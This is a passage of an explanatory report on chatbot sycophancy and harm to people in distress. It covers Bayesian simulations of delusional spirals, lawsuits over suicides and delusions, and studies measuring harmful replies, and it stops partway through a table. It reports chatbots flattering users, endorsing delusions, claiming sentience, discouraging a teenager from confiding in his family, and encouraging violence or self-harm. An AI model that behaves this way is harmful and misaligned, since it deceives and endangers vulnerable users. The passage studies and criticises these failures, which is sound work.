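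The user's side of the loop is easier to analyse. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated a perfectly rational user who is deciding between a true claim and a false one and starts out giving each 50%. Each round has four steps:

1. The user states one of the claims, choosing it with a probability equal to their current belief in it.
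2. The chatbot receives two pieces of evidence, each with a 60% chance of pointing to the truth.
3. It reports one piece. An impartial reply picks at random and reports truthfully, while a sycophantic reply selects or invents evidence for whatever the user just said.
4. The user updates their belief, assuming that the reply was impartial.

Each report multiplies the odds of the claim it supports by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. One report for the false claim raises the user's belief in it from 50% to 60%, and a second raises it to 69%. Once the false claim is twelve reports ahead, the user's belief in it is above 99%. The loop arises because a user who is 60% sure of the false claim has a 60% chance of stating it next, and a sycophantic chatbot will then confirm it.

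Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy and counted how many users ever became 99% sure of the false claim. Almost none did with an impartial chatbot, but half did when every reply was sycophantic. Even when only 10% of replies were sycophantic, the rate was significantly higher than with an impartial chatbot. A chatbot that invented evidence at random, ignoring the user's opinion, caused fewer of these delusional spirals.

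Two remedies reduced the number of spirals but didn't eliminate them. One made the user aware that the chatbot might be sycophantic. The other restricted the chatbot to true evidence, but it could still pick the evidence that suited the user. Search and citations can't fully solve the problem, because a chatbot can mislead by choosing which accurate facts to present.

The simulation shows that a spiral doesn't require a foolish or ill user, but it can't measure how often spirals happen. Chandra and colleagues consider their ideal user an upper limit on how well people can resist. But the simulated user hears only from the chatbot, so that limit is too low for anyone who also talks to friends or reads a newspaper. The simulation also understates the risk in one way, because its chatbot responds only to the latest message and is not influenced by its own earlier agreement.

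Batista and Griffiths (2026) prove a related result in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*. Suppose every user gives a false idea a 20% chance, and the chatbot keeps producing examples as if each user's current guess were true. The average belief stays at 20%, so the users learn nothing as a group. But each user becomes more certain, and eventually about a fifth of them are almost sure of the false idea.

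In one experiment, 557 people had to guess the rule behind the numbers 2, 4, 6. The rule was that all three numbers are even. GPT-5.1 gave each participant more examples over three rounds, and its instructions differed between groups.

| What the chatbot did | Participants who found the rule |
|---|---|
| Gave even numbers, whatever the participant had guessed | 29.5% |
| Gave examples that contradicted the guess | 14.1% |
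| Praised the participant's thinking | 11.8% |
| Gave examples that fitted the guess | 8.4% |
| Had no instructions about which examples to give | 5.9% |

A chatbot without special instructions increased people's confidence about as much as one told to confirm their guesses. So ordinary chatbot behaviour can make people more confident without helping them, at least in a number puzzle that takes about five minutes.

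Greater certainty isn't always a bad sign, however. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found that conversations with a sycophantic AI made participants more certain that they had chosen well, but also made their choices less polarised on average. The paper suggests this is because flattering replies can still contain useful information, and people may know how to discount the flattery.

### The risk of too much disagreement

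A chatbot trained to always disagree could be wrong in the opposite direction, because it would still be responding to the user's opinion instead of the facts. In Batista and Griffiths' experiment, people whose guesses the chatbot always contradicted found the rule about half as often as people who received examples unrelated to their guesses. They found it more often than people whose guesses the chatbot confirmed, but the difference was not statistically significant.

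Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward for agreement, but only when the user's belief is false. In the workplace example, a penalty of 0.5 would keep the share of validating replies at 40%. Applying the same penalty to a true belief, with otherwise equal rewards, would reduce agreement from 90% to 55%. The method therefore depends on detecting false beliefs reliably, which is difficult when someone describes a family quarrel and the chatbot has only that person's account.

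The evidence seems to conflict on whether a less sycophantic chatbot has to be colder. Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite a 2026 study in *Nature* by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, which found that training models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic. But in Cheng and colleagues' experiment, a warm tone made no significant difference to people's judgements of the dispute.

The two results are compatible because Cheng and colleagues changed the tone of a reply but not its verdict, whereas training for warmth can change both. Training against warmth does not reliably prevent inappropriate agreement either. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a model with criteria that emphasised the opposite of empathy, it agreed inappropriately slightly more often than models trained with a neutral judge. A reply can be both warm and doubtful, such as "Waiting that long must hurt,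 but could she just be busy?" for the user whose sister hasn't answered.

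## Recorded cases of harmful replies to people in distress

The best-known cases of chatbots giving harmful replies to people in distress date from 2020 to 2026. Some chatbots answered a direct question badly or gave advice that did not suit the person. Others stayed in the role of a companion, or agreed with a user's despair or delusions.

The evidence is uneven. One case comes from a test that a company published and another from a user's screenshots, but for most of the recent ones the main source is a lawsuit. A complaint contains only one side's account, and its explanation of why someone died may be wrong even if its quotations from the chat log are accurate. None of the suits described here has produced a verdict.

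### A harmful answer to a direct question

In October 2020 Nabla, a French health technology company, published its tests of GPT-3 on medical tasks, from booking appointments to supporting people with mental health problems. A tester played the patient, so nobody was at risk. When the tester wrote that they felt very bad and wanted to kill themselves, GPT-3 replied that it was sorry to hear that and could help. The tester then asked whether they should, and GPT-3 answered, "I think you should."

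This case is the closest of all to pure imitation. GPT-3 was then a base model continuing a dialogue between a patient and an assistant. The reply fits the form of the patient's question, because "I think you should" is a common answer to questions that begin "Should I". It would have been good advice if the patient had asked about seeing a doctor, but it didn't fit the subject of the question. In the appointment test, GPT-3 also lost track of a patient's request for no appointments after 6 p.m.

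One sampled reply can't show how often GPT-3 would have given that answer. Nabla concluded that the model lacked the expertise for medical work, and OpenAI had not offered it for that purpose. OpenAI's guidelines already described health care as a use in which mistakes could cause serious harm.

### Advice for the wrong person

Tessa was a chatbot on the website of the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity. In May 2023, as NEDA prepared to close its staffed helpline, Sharon Maxwell, an activist who had suffered from an eating disorder, reported that Tessa had given her dieting advice, including to count calories. Alexis Conason, a psychologist, tried the chatbot and received similar advice. NEDA took Tessa offline on 30 May.

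Tessa had begun as a scripted program that took users through a fixed course on body image. A team led by Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, a psychologist at Washington University in St. Louis, wrote its messages. In a randomised trial with about 700 women, that version reduced concerns about weight and shape.

Cass, the company that ran the software, later added a question-and-answer feature that used generative AI. Its chief executive, Michiel Rauws, told NPR that the feature was part of a 2022 upgrade and that NEDA's contract allowed it. NEDA said nobody had told it about the change and that it would not have approved it. The researchers' script did not contain dieting advice, so the harmful replies almost certainly came from the new feature. The trial took place before the feature existed, so its good results do not apply to the feature's replies.

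Advice about counting calories is common in text written for the general public, and some of it is accurate. It was harmful here because the reply suited the typical person who asks such a question, and people who contact an eating disorder charity are unlikely to be typical.

*OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* (Field, 2026) reports that the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued OpenAI on 27 October 2026. She had reportedly told ChatGPT that her anti-seizure drug slowed her thinking. Her parents allege that ChatGPT drew up a schedule for reducing the drug that was keeping her alive, and that this amounted to practising medicine without a licence.

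This is a borderline case, because she was asking about a side effect and was not in despair. It could be unsuitable advice or sycophancy, depending on whether ChatGPT proposed the reduction or went along with her wish for one. Doctors do reduce doses in stages, so a schedule can look professional and still be dangerous for a patient who should not stop.

In the other suit, reported in CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis*, David Rosenthal, 39, alleges that ChatGPT helped him choose medications, gave him dosing instructions and reassured him when he decided not to follow his doctor's advice. He was hospitalised with mental health problems soon after he began consulting it. An OpenAI spokesperson, responding to a different suit, said that ChatGPT is no substitute for medical or mental health care.

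### Companions that stay in character

In March 2023 the Belgian newspaper *La Libre* reported that a man in his thirties had died by suicide after talking for six weeks to a chatbot on an app called Chai. The chatbot was called Eliza, like Weizenbaum's program. The man had become extremely anxious about climate change. His widow showed the chat logs to journalists, who reported that the chatbot had encouraged his idea of giving his life in exchange for AI saving the planet, and had told him that the two of them would live together in paradise. She believed that he would still be alive without the chatbot.

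A founder of Chai acknowledged the case, and the company began to show a supportive message under conversations on dangerous subjects. Thomas Rianlan, one of the company's founders, told *Vice* that it would be wrong to blame the open model behind the chatbot, because Chai had tuned the chatbot to be more emotional, fun and engaging. The harmful replies therefore came from a romantic persona that the chatbot had learned by imitating human text and that Chai chose to strengthen through further training.

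*Garcia v. Character Technologies* concerns a persona that the user picked from a catalogue on Character.AI, where people can talk to characters that other users have designed. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, became deeply attached to a character based on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. He died by suicide in February 2024, and his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies and Google that October.

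In chat logs quoted by the *New York Times*, the character told him not to talk about suicide and said that she would die if she lost him, which discouraged him in the way a lover in a story would. In the last exchange, he wrote about coming home to her, and she urged him to come as soon as possible. Her reply would be unremarkable in a romance, but Garcia alleges that her son meant dying when he wrote about coming home.

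If so, this was partly a failure of conversational grounding. The character replied as if "home" were a place in the story and didn't ask what he meant, even though he had mentioned suicide before. A chatbot meant to stay in character is less likely to ask such a question, because it would interrupt the fiction.

Character Technologies denied liability and later added notices that direct users to a crisis line. In November 2025 it barred people under 18 from open-ended conversations with its characters. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* notes that the parties settled *Garcia* before any judge or jury decided whether the chatbot had contributed to the boy's death.

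### Agreement with despair

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 26 August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam, that April. Adam first used ChatGPT for help with homework, according to Tech Justice Law (2025), an organisation that represents plaintiffs in such cases. The parents allege that over several months the chatbot advised him about suicide, helped him write a note and kept him from turning to family and close friends (Fortune, 2025).

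Adam's parents describe some good replies. They say ChatGPT encouraged him to think positively until January 2025 and later told him to seek medical attention after he hurt himself. But they also allege that it discouraged him from confiding in his mother. When he wrote that he wanted his family to find a sign of what he was planning and stop him, it allegedly advised him to keep the sign hidden and to let their conversation be the first place where someone saw him.

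That alleged reply is among the most serious in these cases because it concerned a chance for someone else to step in. It combines the companion role with sycophancy, since the chatbot accepted Adam's feeling that nobody at home noticed him. But it does not fit sycophancy completely, because Adam had said he wanted his family to stop him, and a chatbot that simply agreed with him would have supported that wish.

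The parents' *First Amended Complaint* includes claims for defective design, failure to warn and negligence. They allege that OpenAI's monitoring software repeatedly flagged Adam's messages but nobody acted on the warnings, and that before releasing GPT-4o, the company removed a rule that would have ended such conversations. If they are right, both the model and the product built around it failed.

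According to the lawsuit over Alice Carrier's death, ChatGPT gave her better advice at the start than at the end. Carrier, a web developer in Montreal, died by suicide in July 2025, aged 24. Her mother, Kristie Carrier, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 11 June 2026. Cyprus Mail reports that Alice began using ChatGPT in 2023 to fix computer problems and started asking it about her suicidal thoughts the following year.

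According to the complaint, ChatGPT at first told her to contact a crisis line or emergency services, and it suggested a crisis line again after she said she had attempted suicide. When she replied that such lines did not help, it allegedly echoed her doubts. Futurism's *These Logs of ChatGPT Allegedly Driving a Suicidal Woman to Her Death* quotes a reply telling her that she deserved "real, gentle support" and not "cold scripts".

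Sycophancy explains this sequence well. The chatbot first suggested a crisis line, which is a standard reply to a mention of suicide. Her objection then added an opinion to the context, which the next reply could match or contradict. Some agreement would have been reasonable, because people do have bad experiences with crisis lines. A safer reply would have acknowledged this and helped her find another person to contact.

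A month before her death, ChatGPT told her that she did not need to die, but also offered to be the person who would sit with her until the storm passed. Like "I'm here with you", this offer implied a presence the software could not provide. In her complaint, her mother accuses OpenAI of designing ChatGPT to use phrases such as "I am here with you" and "I understand" that mimic empathy without the judgement needed to recognise a crisis.

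The day before she died, Alice wrote to the chatbot that there was no other way out. Cyprus Mail quotes part of the reply: "Maybe this is just the end." Futurism's longer excerpt shows that those words end a sentence in which the chatbot imagined hearing her story from someone else and wrote that it would probably feel as she did. In full, the reply reads more like empathy that turned into agreement than like an instruction, but it was still a terrible reply to someone who had just said she was going to try again.

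Kristie Carrier alleges that her daughter mentioned suicidal thoughts more than a dozen times without OpenAI's systems ending a conversation or sending one to a person for review. OpenAI called the situation heartbreaking and said the version of ChatGPT her daughter used was no longer available. The company also said it had continued to improve ChatGPT's replies with advice from mental health experts.

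### Agreement with delusions

Christian Faith Madison, a 29-year-old woman from Alabama, died by suicide in June 2025. *You Are Not Delusional... You Are Prophetic* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes the lawsuit her family filed in California a year later. Madison had started using ChatGPT in December 2024 for ordinary tasks such as emails and expenses. Her family alleges that GPT-4o later fed her grandiose religious delusions, including with the reply quoted in the article's title, and so encouraged her suicide.

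IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Allegedly Told Woman She Had to Die* adds that, according to the complaint, ChatGPT told Madison she had to die to fulfil a prophecy and would return in a purified form. OpenAI did not answer Harrison Dupré's request for comment, but it disputes the allegations, according to IBTimes UK.

If the quotations are accurate, they fit a delusional spiral. They may also show a change of persona, since they resemble the mystical prose that models wrote when Lu and colleagues steered them away from the Assistant persona. Nobody outside the case has measured whether GPT-4o's persona changed during Madison's conversations.

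Michael Lines, a 34-year-old Californian, says he repeatedly told ChatGPT that he took medication for bipolar disorder, according to Reuters' *ChatGPT sued for 'fueling delusions'* (2026). He alleges that during a manic episode it affirmed his belief that he was Jesus Christ and later posed as a divine being itself. He attempted suicide and survived. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) includes claims for defective design, failure to warn and negligence.

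If Lines's account is right, he mentioned his diagnosis to ChatGPT at least some of the time, and a clinician who read those messages would have recognised his belief as a likely symptom. ChatGPT's replies therefore fit sycophancy better than a lack of information, which could explain the unsuitable replies from Nabla's GPT-3 and Tessa. Lines also alleges that ChatGPT fuelled his delusions to keep him engaged, but evidence of that motive would have to come from OpenAI's records of how it trained and selected the model, not from a transcript.

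Delusions can also endanger other people. Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology worker, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that his estate alleges ChatGPT told him he was not crazy and that people he knew were trying to kill him. ChatGPT also allegedly told him that their conversations had given it a soul.

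Like OpenAI, Google faces such claims. Joel Gavalas has sued the company over the death of his son Jonathan. He alleges that Jonathan planned a mass attack with Gemini's encouragement and that, after the plan failed, Gemini pressured him to take his own life.

### OpenAI's defences

OpenAI's fullest public response is about the death of Adam Raine. In November 2025 it denied responsibility for the death and argued that any harm came, at least in part, from his "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use" of ChatGPT (quoted in Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*). Its terms of service forbid using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm. The company also said Adam had got around ChatGPT's safeguards, for example by claiming his questions were about a fictional character.

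The misuse argument is weak insofar as it rests on the terms of service. A developer can foresee that some suicidal people will write about suicide regardless of the terms, and the safeguards are supposed to protect those people. The argument about the fictional character is stronger, because a model receives only the text and writers do ask such questions. Its strength depends on how much else in the conversations showed that Adam was writing about himself.

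OpenAI also said that ChatGPT had directed him to crisis services or trusted people more than 100 times. That could be true without refuting the main allegation. One reply advising a boy to hide his plans from his family could matter more than 100 replies recommending outside help, particularly if it comes last. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can "degrade" in long conversations, which makes it harder to blame their failure entirely on the user.

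Another defence is that OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February 2026. This protects current users from the model's particular faults, but it doesn't change what the model wrote in 2025.

The unusually sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 also cannot account for most of the conversations. Adam Raine died on 11 April, two weeks before OpenAI released it. Madison and Alice Carrier died more than a month after OpenAI withdrew it. If sycophancy contributed to these deaths, it came mostly from the ordinary version of GPT-4o.

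### Why transcripts do not establish causation

OpenAI says Adam had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT. It also says he found information elsewhere, including on another AI system, and appealed to people around him who did not respond. His parents blame the chatbot for cutting him off from his family. Both accounts could be partly true, and no one can tell from the chat logs how much each factor contributed.

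The effect of chatbots on suicide is hard to measure, partly because many people in distress now turn to a chatbot for someone to talk to. In a 2025 court filing, lawyers for the plaintiffs said that over 700 million people used ChatGPT each week. At the worldwide suicide rate of about 9 per 100,000 people a year, a group of that size would have about 63,000 suicides a year, or 1,200 a week, even if ChatGPT had no effect on anyone. Many of the people who died would have left conversations about despair. The existence of such conversations therefore can't show that the chatbot raised the number of deaths or that it was harmless.

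Selective quotation adds to the problem. Plaintiffs' lawyers choose the most damaging passages from months of messages, and OpenAI's lawyers have an equal interest in choosing the referrals to crisis services. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), a post on a blog by law professors, calls the plaintiffs' filing partisan but potentially helpful. The two versions of the reply to Alice Carrier show how much a few missing words can change a reader's impression. Full logs would solve the selection problem but would still leave out system prompts, saved memories and the rest of a person's life.

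Researchers can rerun a conversation with a different model to see whether the replies improve, as Lu and colleagues did when they capped a model's activations. But they can't observe whether better replies would have changed what happened to the person. Courts have to estimate that from other evidence, and gathering it can be painful. OpenAI asked the Raines for footage from Adam's memorial services and the names of everyone who had supervised him in the previous five years, requests their lawyer called "despicable".

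Some cases have fewer other possible explanations. Mathias Habib, who died in April 2026 at 15, had no history of mental health problems, and a police investigation found no cause in his family or emotional life, according to Tech Justice Law (2026). His parents allege that ChatGPT drew him into philosophical conversations that convinced him life was suffering. His death is stronger evidence of a chatbot's effect than one that followed years of suicidal thoughts. But the account comes from the family's lawyers, and other causes may have gone unnoticed.

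The legal standard for causation is less strict than a scientist's might be. In California, a plaintiff usually has to show that the defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in the harm, which means more than a remote or trivial factor but not necessarily the only cause. Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts therefore do not automatically defeat the Raines' claim, although they would matter if OpenAI could show that he would have died anyway.

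Causation can also differ between two deaths on the same day. In April 2026 a federal judge, Richard Seeborg, refused to dismiss the suit by Soelberg's estate. He reasoned that a state court suit by the estate of Soelberg's mother was not enough reason to do so, because whether ChatGPT encouraged delusions in a way that led Soelberg to kill her is not necessarily the same question as whether it led him to kill himself.

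### Where the lawsuits stand

Most of the suits against OpenAI are at an early stage. In *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), a San Francisco Superior Court order of 3 February, Judge Stephen Murphy granted a request to handle 12 of them together and paused them until a trial judge took over the group. OpenAI supported the request and the Raines opposed it. The order did not address whether any of the allegations were true.

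By June 2026, according to Kristie Carrier's lawyers, the group had grown to include 18 suits by families of people who had died by suicide or attempted it. In October Tech Justice Law expected three more to join, including the Habibs'. The table gives the latest reported status of the main suits.

| Suit | Filed | Chatbot | Latest reported position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garcia | October 2024 | Character.AI | Settled before a ruling on the merits |
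| Raine | August 2025 | ChatGPT | Grouped with other suits in February 2026 |
| Soelberg's estate | December 2025 | ChatGPT | Judge refused to dismiss it in April 2026 |
| Carrier | June 2026 | ChatGPT | Pending |
| Madison | June 2026 | ChatGPT | Pending |
| Lines | July 2026 | ChatGPT | Pending |
| Parents of the woman with epilepsy | October 2026 | ChatGPT | Pending |

Whether a chatbot is a product is unsettled, and it matters because the strictest rules on defective design apply to products and not to services. The National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) reports that OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software based service" and that the judge in *Garcia* found Character.AI to be a product, but Mondaq says the question remained open.

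Moody's' *Section 230 immunity for AI chatbot lawsuits 2026* helps to reconcile them. It reports that the judge let the product claims proceed where they concerned features of the app, such as its lack of age checks, but not where they concerned ideas the chatbot expressed. The ruling allowed the case to continue but did not establish that the features were defective.

Companies may also argue that a chatbot's replies are protected speech. The judge in *Garcia* was not prepared to accept this at that early stage of the case. Another possible defence is Section 230, a federal law that generally protects online services from liability for what other people post. It fits chatbots poorly because the company's own model writes the replies.

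A recent social media case suggests how courts may treat these defences. Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation* describes a California trial in which a jury held Meta and YouTube liable for harm to a child. In June 2026 the judge let the verdict stand because it rested on the platforms' design rather than on content people had posted.

Design is harder to separate from content in a chatbot than in a video app. A court can consider the app's endless feed without considering what any one video says. A chatbot's sycophancy is also a result of design, but it reaches the user only through the wording of replies. Plaintiffs will find the separation easier when they complain about a missing age check or a warning that nobody acted on.

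### State lawsuits and new laws

In June 2026, Florida became the first US state to sue OpenAI. It accuses the company of harming children by giving guidance on self-harm, providing information to school shooters and addicting young users. The Florida Attorney General is suing under the state's law against deceptive and unfair trade practices and under common law.

On 14 October, the attorneys general of eight more states (Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia) sued OpenAI, each in their own state's courts. Taylor, Friedman and Matelis (2026) write in *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* that all eight accuse OpenAI of advertising ChatGPT as safe although its design put children and other vulnerable people in serious danger.

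These suits partly avoid the problem of causation, because a state that sues over deceptive marketing generally has to show that a company misled the public, not that a particular conversation caused a particular death. The evidence would be OpenAI's public statements and what it knew when it made them, and the transcripts would mainly serve as examples.

Several states have also passed laws on companion chatbots. New York's, in effect since November 2025, requires operators to have a procedure for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring users to crisis services, and to remind users regularly that they are not talking to a person. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires companies to publish a similar procedure, adds protections for users they know to be minors, and lets people injured by a violation sue.

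Since May 2025, Utah has required mental health chatbots to disclose that they are not human and has restricted what companies may do with users' data. Nevada has forbidden companies since July 2025 to claim that an AI system can provide mental health care. In August 2025, Illinois banned AI therapy unless a licensed professional provides it, with fines of up to $10,000 for each violation.

New York's and California's laws came too late for Adam Raine, Madison and Alice Carrier, and would have fit some of the alleged failures better than others. ChatGPT referred Alice Carrier to a crisis line, so a duty to make referrals would not have been enough. California also requires operators to prevent replies that promote suicide, which comes closer to her mother's complaint. Madison's conversation about prophecy might not have triggered either state's procedure until she mentioned dying. Tessa's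 dieting advice involved no mention of suicide, and Illinois could have applied its ban only if it treated a body-image course as therapy.

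## How often chatbots respond badly to people in distress, and when

In recorded cases, chatbots have replied very badly to people in distress. These cases can't show how often this happens, because nobody counted the good replies alongside them. Researchers who count both good and bad replies have to choose which conversations to include, and that choice can change the result as much as the choice of chatbot does.

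### Chatbots in the role of a therapist

Moore, Grabb and colleagues (2025), in *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses*, tested GPT-4o and four versions of Llama as therapists. They summarised ten professional guides and manuals in each model's system prompt, including advice not to stigmatise clients or go along with delusions, so the models had more guidance than they would get in an ordinary chat.

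In one experiment on stigma, models read descriptions of an invented person with depression, schizophrenia, alcohol dependence or only everyday troubles. They then answered survey questions, such as whether they would be willing to work closely with that person. GPT-4o gave a stigmatising answer 38% of the time and the largest Llama model 75%, but no model stigmatised the person with everyday troubles. The researchers acknowledge that such answers may not predict how a model behaves elsewhere. The answers are also hard to interpret because a chatbot has no colleagues or neighbours.

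The other experiment tested the models' replies to clients. A psychiatrist on the team wrote ten messages, two for each of five symptoms, and each message had a yes-or-no question for judging the reply. In one message, the client was convinced they were already dead, and the question was whether the reply told them they were probably alive. None of the models' replies did, though all of them asked the client to say more.

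The models replied appropriately to nearly all the messages that showed mania, about 80% of those that showed suicidal thoughts, and typically about 60% of those that showed hallucinations or obsessive-compulsive symptoms. They did worst on delusions, where GPT-4o and the largest Llama model replied appropriately only about 45% of the time. Overall, every model replied appropriately less than 80% of the time, compared with 93% for 16 human therapists.

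The researchers also tested five chatbots that companies or app stores offered for therapy or emotional support, which replied appropriately about half the time. Noni, from the therapy platform 7 Cups, did worst, at around 40%. But each chatbot answered only ten messages, so a single reply changes its score by ten percentage points. The researchers also tested the main models with only two messages per symptom, and newer models have replaced all of those models.

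### The logs of 19 people who reported harm

For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) collected the chat logs of 19 people who had reported psychological harm from using a chatbot, many of them through a support group. The logs contain 391,562 messages, and most of the conversations were with GPT-4o. They defined 28 codes, such as "the user expresses suicidal thoughts", and used a Gemini model to identify which applied to each message.

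Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages. In 21.2% of its messages, the chatbot claimed or implied that it was sentient. The paper reports markers of sycophancy in over 80% of chatbot messages in one passage and over 70% in another.

Both sycophancy figures sound worse than they are, because one of the markers is summarising what the user has just said, which good listeners also do. Chatbots did this in 36.3% of their messages. More worryingly, they attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5% of their messages. One chatbot told a user that an idea was the kind of thing that becomes worth billions.

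The researchers read every message that Gemini had marked as suicidal or violent and confirmed 69 messages about suicide or self-harm and 82 about violence towards others. The table shows how often each kind of response appeared within the next three messages.

| Chatbot's response | After suicidal thoughts | After violent thoughts |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledged the user's feelings | 66.2% | 59.6% |
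| Discouraged harm | 56.4% | 16.7% |
| Encouraged or facilitated harm | 9.9% | 33.3% |

The paper says elsewhere that chatbots encouraged or facilitated violence in 17% of cases. That may be a slip, since 17% is also the share of cases in which they discouraged it. Even by the lower figure, the chatbots encouraged violence about as often as they discouraged it. Discouragement was much more common than encouragement in the suicidal conversations, but the 9.9% still represents about seven messages from people at risk.

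These percentages come from the chat logs of people who had all reported harm, and Moore and colleagues left out logs that showed no sign of delusion. The study had no comparison group of ordinary users. Someone who enjoys romantic role-play with a chatbot without harm might also have a log full of claims to sentience.

### How far to trust an automated judge

Nobody could read 391,562 messages closely, so the results depend on how well Gemini applied the codes. Human raters checked 560 of its decisions, and it agreed with the majority of them 77.9% of the time. Some of this agreement would have happened by chance. Cohen's kappa, written κ, corrects for that:

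> κ = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The reported κ is 0.566, on a scale where random guessing scores 0 and perfect agreement scores 1. This implies that about 49% agreement would be expected by chance. The human raters scored 0.613 on a similar measure of their agreement with one another. Gemini was therefore nearly as consistent as a person, but the human raters also often disagreed about whether a message was, for example, delusional.

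Gemini's labeling mistakes matter most for rare kinds of message. It marked 133 messages as violent, but the researchers confirmed only 82 of them. They confirmed 69 of the 81 it marked as expressing suicidal thoughts. Their checks could not reveal any violent or suicidal messages that Gemini had missed. Nobody checked every message for the other codes, so figures such as 15.5% and 21.2% are approximate.

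### Replaying the conversations to newer models

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026), by the same research group, tested newer models on 18 of these people's logs. The researchers selected 589 stretches of conversation, most of them about 20 messages long. At each of the user's messages, they gave the model the original transcript up to that point and scored its reply for 16 behaviours. They then discarded the reply, so the next test also used the original transcript.

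The table shows two of the categories. Delusion-linked replies include those that endorse a false belief, claim the chatbot is sentient or exaggerate what it can do.

| Source of the replies | Delusion-linked | Facilitated harm |
|---|---|---|
| Original transcripts | 86.2% | 11.7% |
| Grok 4.20, without reasoning | 70.0% | 11.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.1% | 8.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 56.0% | 5.6% |
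| GPT-4o, run again | 50.3% | 6.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.6% | Under 1% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 11.2% | 0% |

GPT-5.4 also discouraged harm in 63.2% of the relevant replies, compared with 25.0% in the original transcripts. However, models that rarely produce delusion-linked replies don't always discourage harm. A small Qwen model produced them only 12.8% of the time but discouraged harm in just 5.0% of the relevant replies.

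Newer and larger models sometimes did worse than older and smaller ones. GPT-4o produced more delusion-linked replies than the older GPT-4 Turbo, whose rate was 32.3%. Claude Opus 4.7 expressed affection, a special bond with the user, or similar sentiments in 27.0% of the relevant replies, about twice the rate of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

Extra reasoning before the reply made little difference. A large Qwen model often reasoned that the conversation was role-play or creative writing, and so within its safety rules. In one case it wrote that it should not claim to be sentient in a scientific sense, but was alive within the story.

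### Why GPT-4o did better the second time

Most of the original replies came from GPT-4o, but when the researchers ran GPT-4o again, its rate of delusion-linked replies was 50.3%, compared with 86.2% originally. Much of the difference probably comes from how they chose the conversations.

Suppose a model endorses a false belief in half of its replies, at random. A researcher collects 100 replies and keeps the 50 that endorsed one. The rate among these is 100%, but if the model answers the same 50 messages again, it will endorse a false belief only about 25 times. The rate falls because the researcher kept only replies that were bad by chance, even though the model has not improved.

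Moore and colleagues selected conversation excerpts in which the chatbot had shown the behaviours they wanted to test, so they expected the rerun to score lower. They suggest it might also score lower because the original chatbots may have had system prompts, memories from other conversations or slightly different versions of the model that the test did not reproduce. If these differences made the original replies worse, the test underestimates how badly a chatbot behaves in a real product.

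The rerun is therefore the fairer baseline for measuring progress. From GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, the rate of delusion-linked replies fell by about 35 percentage points, or just over two thirds. Comparing GPT-5.4 with the original transcripts would make the drop look twice as large in percentage points.

GPT-5.4 discouraged harm far more often than the original chatbot, and the way the conversations were selected cannot explain the improvement. The researchers chose conversations in which the original chatbot had discouraged harm at some point, which should have made its rate look better than usual.

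The test could also make newer models look worse than they are. Each one has to continue a conversation in which another chatbot has already praised and encouraged the user, and the newer model's own replies might have kept the conversation from reaching that point. The judge, GPT-5.1, may have favored GPT-5.4, since both come from the same company. The paper reports a κ of 0.566, but this comes from the earlier study, in which Gemini was the judge, so it doesn't show how well GPT-5.1 agreed with people.

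### The effect of a longer conversation

Chatbots' replies got worse when Moore and colleagues included more of the earlier conversation. With 350 additional earlier messages, the rate at which chatbots failed to discourage self-harm when the user expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%.

One explanation for the effect of length is that a model imitates the earlier replies in its context, so more bad examples produce more bad replies. The researchers tested this by controlling for how often the chatbot had already shown the same behaviour. Even then, every 100 extra messages raised delusion-linked replies by about 4 percentage points and expressions of attachment by about 6, and lowered the discouragement of harm by about 4. Length had no clear effect on sycophancy.

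Longer conversations do not always lead to worse replies. In the 2025 study of chatbots as therapists, Moore and colleagues put parts of real therapy transcripts before some of the test messages, and the replies became slightly more appropriate. The content of the earlier text probably explains the difference. A therapist's careful questions give the model a better example to continue than months of praise for a user's secret discovery. Bhattacharjee and colleagues similarly found that an earlier conversation about science slightly reduced inappropriate agreement.

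In the 19 logs from people who reported harm, half of the conversations had 14 messages or fewer. The average was about 82, so a few very long conversations contain a large share of the messages. A safety test that stops after a few turns would miss most of what these users read.

After the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. After the chatbot claimed to be sentient, it was more than 50% longer. Moore and colleagues accounted for how far through the conversation each message came, but they could not tell whether such messages kept people talking or whether the most attached users were more likely both to express romantic interest and to keep writing.

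### How many users show signs of crisis

Only the companies have enough data to estimate how common such conversations are among all users. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives the shares in the table. The last column shows each share multiplied by the 900 million weekly users reported in OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026).

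| Sign | Share of weekly users | People per week |
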